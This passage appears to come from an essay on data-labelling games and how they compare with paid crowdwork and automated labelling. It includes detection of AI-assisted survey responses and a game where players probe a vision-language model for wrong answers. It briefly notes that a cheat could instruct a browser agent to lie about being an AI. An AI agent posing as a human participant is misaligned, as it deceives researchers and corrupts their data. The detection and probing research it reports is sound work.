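No rule can reveal reasoning that the model didn't write down. Researchers can at least check whether the written reasoning affected the answer, by changing or deleting sentences and letting the model continue to its final answer. Suppose the model writes "the sender wants a call today" and researchers change "today" to "next week". If the model still answers "urgent", its answer probably didn't depend on that sentence. But the model may have taken "today" straight from the email, so the researchers would have to change it there as well.

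## Is a game still worth building when models can label data?

In 2006, Peekaboom's unpaid players located objects in images, a job that no program could do. Programs can now find and outline most everyday objects, so a new game has to collect something that models can't supply. It also has to compete with paying people to do the same work.

### Games and paid workers

A game is expensive to build and cheap to run, while paid work is the reverse. Thaler, Simperl and Wölger gave the same categorisation task to players of their game OntoPronto and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (*An Experiment in Comparing Human-Computation Techniques*, 2012). Sabou, Bontcheva and colleagues made a similar comparison with their game Climate Quiz (*Games with a Purpose or Mechanised Labour?*, 2013). Facebook users played it by choosing the relation between two terms, such as "coal" and "fossil fuel", and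 paid workers did the same task on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower.

| | OntoPronto (game) | Mechanical Turk | Climate Quiz (game) | CrowdFlower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 5 months | 1 month | 2 months | 2 days |
| Estimated cost to build | $22,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 | $450 |
| Payment per item | $0 | $0.74 | $0 | $0.18 |
| Correct answers | 97% | 99% | 72% | 75% |
| Contributors | 270 | 16 | 648 | 83 |

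Sabou and colleagues estimated the building costs from a researcher's salary. They also put Thaler's payments at under $0.20 per correct answer, so the $0.74 is doubtful. Quality was similar in both comparisons, but the 75% depends on how the researchers combined the workers' votes, and it falls to 59% under the game's own rule. The pairs were also fairly easy. Sabou and colleagues had to cancel a trial with randomly chosen pairs because no worker could answer its test questions.

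If $F$ is the cost of building each version and $c$ is the payment per item, the game becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{F_{\text{game}} - F_{\text{paid}}}{c}$$

items. For Climate Quiz, that is $8,550 divided by $0.183, or about 46,700 pairs. Between April and October 2012, its players settled 424. At that rate, the game would have needed more than fifty years to pay for itself.

Most of the building cost is programmers' time, which coding models have probably reduced. But even if Climate Quiz had cost only $1,500 to build, it would have needed about 5,700 pairs, which would have taken roughly seven years because too few people played. Sabou and colleagues had to keep advertising it. Successful games have running costs too. EyeWire, whose players trace neurons through brain images, relies on professional engineers to develop and maintain it.

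A popular game can still save money on a very large labeling job. Sabou and colleagues cite an estimate that annotating a million words of text would cost $1,000,000 with experts, about $400,000 on Mechanical Turk and $218,000 with the game Phrase Detectives.

Players may also do better work when the task is hard. *To Play or Not to Play* (Krause and Kizilcec, 2015) compared players recruited from two gaming sites with paid workers from CrowdFlower. Some labelled pictures, and others wrote questions that a news excerpt could answer. Judges found no reliable difference between the two groups' labels, but they rated the players' questions at 0.92 out of 1 and the workers' at 0.78. The players had chosen the game and could leave when it bored them, and the analysis included only people who had given at least ten answers. The difference may therefore reflect who stayed more than the game's effect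 on them.

The $0 in the table is also unusual for research games. *Eye into AI* and FindItOut paid their players, and ClickMe offered prizes.

### What happened to labelling games

Google licensed the ESP Game and launched it as Google Image Labeler in August 2006. Within a month, some players were typing words such as "abrasives", "carcinoma" and "congenita" whatever the picture showed. Players could see their partner's guesses after each game, so the habit spread from one pair to the next. Von Ahn and Dabbish had worried about this kind of shared plan. Google filtered out the words in early 2007 and closed the game in 2011. A version launched in 2016 doesn't pair players and asks people whether pictures belong in a category.

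In object location, people have also moved from producing data to checking it. Meta's model SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in a picture. To train it, the researchers had one model propose phrases and another draw the outlines, and people accepted or rejected the results. The researchers then used these decisions to train language models to do the checking, which roughly doubled the speed of the process and left people to correct the hardest cases.

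Once the process worked well, it produced another 1.4 billion outlines with no people involved. At Peekaboom's rate of about 110 seconds of human time per box, that many boxes would have taken nearly 5,000 years of non-stop play. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process a picture with more than a hundred objects. Meta's later update, *SAM 3.1*, changes how the model tracks several objects at once.

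SAM 3 accepts only simple phrases, but researchers have also automated labeling for harder requests. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates both requests about a picture and the matching outlines without human annotators. The pipeline also generates trick requests, such as asking for the wooden chair when the only chair is metal.

General-purpose models can sometimes locate an object even when they can't answer a question about it. Popa, Zhang and Dimitriadis (2026), in *SEE*, took 41 questions about small details that Qwen3.5-4B had answered wrongly and asked the model where to look. Its box overlapped the correct one by at least 0.5 on 20 of the 41, by the same formula that von Ahn and colleagues used.

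Models can even play something close to a full reveal game. In Min, Kim and colleagues' *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), one model sees a picture and its answer and proposes visual clues in words, such as a pair of keys for a painting of Saint Peter. A second model discards any clue that isn't visible in the picture. The researchers also remove clues that give the answer away, then keep only those that let the second model name the answer without the picture.

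Min and colleagues inserted such clues into the written reasoning of four other models, just before a wrong guess. The models then gave the right answer 13.3 percentage points more often than without them. A general description of the picture added only 2.1 points. The clues evidently help models, but someone who doesn't know that keys are Saint Peter's traditional symbol would learn little from them.

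SAM 3 hasn't removed the need for human judgement either. It isn't obvious whether "mirror" includes the frame, or which rooms count as "cozy". Carion and colleagues therefore had three experts mark the test pictures and accepted more than one interpretation as correct.

### When a program joins the game

Von Ahn and colleagues' argument that no program could play Peekaboom properly no longer holds. A vision-language model can pass the seed-image checks by recognising the object shown, such as a dog, and its clicks may well produce a good bounding box.

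A competent program playing in place of a person does little harm if researchers only want to know where the dog is in an image. But its rounds are worthless for measuring how much of the dog people need to see to recognize it, and those rounds are harder to spot when the program plays carefully.

Recent evidence suggests that paid research participants on good platforms still rarely use AI to complete studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly with their records on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and the share hadn't detectably risen in over three years. Although 68% had used it for a study at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

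The true figure could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that programs working without a human make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms.

AI use seems to be much more common among participants on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on both sites in the summer of 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm these suspicions, and the Prolific figure represents only four people out of fifty, but the gap is very large. Several of the experiments described earlier, including Deng and colleagues' Bubbles, used players recruited on Mechanical Turk, so anyone repeating them would be wise to recruit elsewhere.

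Some checks for AI use still work reasonably well. The best evidence in Xu and Malkin's survey was a record of people copying a question and then pasting in a long answer from elsewhere. Odd questions also helped. When asked what shape a red ball is, 80% of the suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said it was round or a circle. A simple comprehension question was passed by 67% of the suspected users, compared with 91% of the rest. Models can easily answer such questions, so these people were probably clicking through the multiple-choice parts themselves without reading.

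Fast completion is a poor sign of AI use, since the suspected users took longer than other people, if anything. Yet in Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues' *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers in their own data named unusually fast completion as a sign. When Xu and Malkin tried to prevent AI use on Mechanical Turk by blocking copy and paste, suspected use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

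A reveal game produces clicks and one-word guesses, so there is little pasted text to detect. Time pressure makes it awkward for a person to consult a chatbot, but it wouldn't slow down a program that plays without a person. Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies, which suits a game with regular players. It may also help to ask players directly whether they are AI. When Xu and Malkin tested AI agents that operate a web browser, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people, though a cheat could presumably instruct an agent to lie.

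### A game about a model's mistakes

People can still help find what a model gets wrong. Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, built a game on the messaging app Telegram that attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks. A player sees a picture and asks the vision-language model MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2.5-8B questions about it, trying to get a wrong answer. The player marks each answer right or wrong.

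Each session has ten pictures. Five are simple pictures that the model describes well, and on these the game sometimes prompts the model to include a small error in its answer. Players earn 20 points for catching a wrong answer on a simple picture and nothing on the other five, but they don't know which pictures can earn points. The simple pictures work much like Peekaboom's seed images.

The game uses them to estimate how far to trust a player. If it plants errors in a share $t$ of the answers, and the player marks a share $h$ of the planted errors and a share $f$ of the sound answers as wrong, the chance that a marked answer really is wrong is

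$$\frac{h\,t}{h\,t + f\,(1-t)}.$$

If half the answers are wrong, and a player marks 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, then $0.40/0.45$, or 89%, of the marked answers are wrong. This is above the game's 80% threshold, so the game keeps the questions that this player marked on the harder pictures. But the calculation assumes that a marked answer is equally likely to be wrong on both kinds of picture. If the model were wrong on only a fifth of the player's questions about harder pictures, $0.16/0.24$, or 67%, of the answers marked there would be wrong.

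The scoring system also doesn't reward hard questions. A player can ask how many cats there are and wait for a planted error. Players still found real weaknesses in the model, which scored only 0.147 out of 1 on a sample of their questions.

Yadav and colleagues trained the model on 2,683 of these questions and tested it on another 1,000, with GPT-4 grading the answers. The score rose to 0.477 (0.447 in another part of the paper), while the much larger GPT-4V scored 0.637. On ten existing tests, the trained model did slightly better on six and worse on four, falling from 87.9 to 82.2 on one. The data clearly helped this model with the kind of question that players ask, but not much with anything else. The same data improved the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B on nine of the ten tests.

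The players supplied questions and verdicts. Trained staff wrote the correct answers, and a language model tidied them up. Yadav and colleagues plan to have a model write the questions as well, which would further reduce the players' role.

### Unpaid play and disclosure

The Telegram game offered its top players $150 in cash and promised cryptocurrency later, so almost all of its 50,000 players will have received no cash. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether they enjoyed themselves and knew what they were contributing to. Sabou and colleagues treat games as mostly free of ethical problems and are more concerned about paid work, where wages could be below $2 an hour and workers had few rights. But Krause and Kizilcec point out that players rarely know about the task behind a game, and some players of Google Image Labeler called it exploitative and deceptive.

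Asking people to play for a few minutes without pay can be fair, but only if they enjoy it and know that someone else is using the results. A designer can tell them before the first round what the game records, including any keystrokes, and who will use it. Xu and Malkin told participants that what they typed and clicked would be recorded, and paid everyone, including those suspected of using AI. Paying everyone is sensible when the signs of AI use are unreliable. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 39% had rejected submissions because of them.

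### What only people can supply

One test of whether a game needs human players is whether a program could play every round and produce equally good data. A program often could if the game collects labels, boxes or lists of possible clues. People have to play when the aim is to learn how much of a picture they need, which explanations they understand, or what they wrongly believe about a model. Their mistakes are part of that data, so a program that plays better than they do would give the wrong answer.

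Even so, researchers have some reason to use models as stand-ins for players. A model can play thousands of rounds overnight, which would expose broken pictures and ambiguous labels before anyone pays a participant. Carion and colleagues' automated checkers were nearly as accurate as people at judging outlines. Deep Reveal suggests using language models in place of its players.

The case against replacing people with models is that models don't respond as people do, as Hong and Roth found when they gave both the same explanations. Xu and Malkin found a similar problem with opinions when they surveyed people about how drone operators should handle their data. The answers they suspected were AI-written covered more themes than the other answers but were more alike. Only 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the rest. A researcher who used such answers in place of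 people's would underestimate how many people want deletion. To find out whether a model is a good enough substitute for people, researchers need human answers to the same questions, and they would have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

The email game proposed earlier needs both. A program can be the reader if the aim is to learn whether a stated reason predicts the model's answers. Testing whether people understand the reason requires human readers, but paying them may be cheaper than building a game. The 18,000 predictions needed to detect a two-point improvement would take 150 hours at 30 seconds each. At the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid, that is $2,250, a quarter of what Climate Quiz cost to build. A game makes more sense for the writers, who have to play many rounds with the same model to learn how it tends to answer, and are more likely to do that if they enjoy it.
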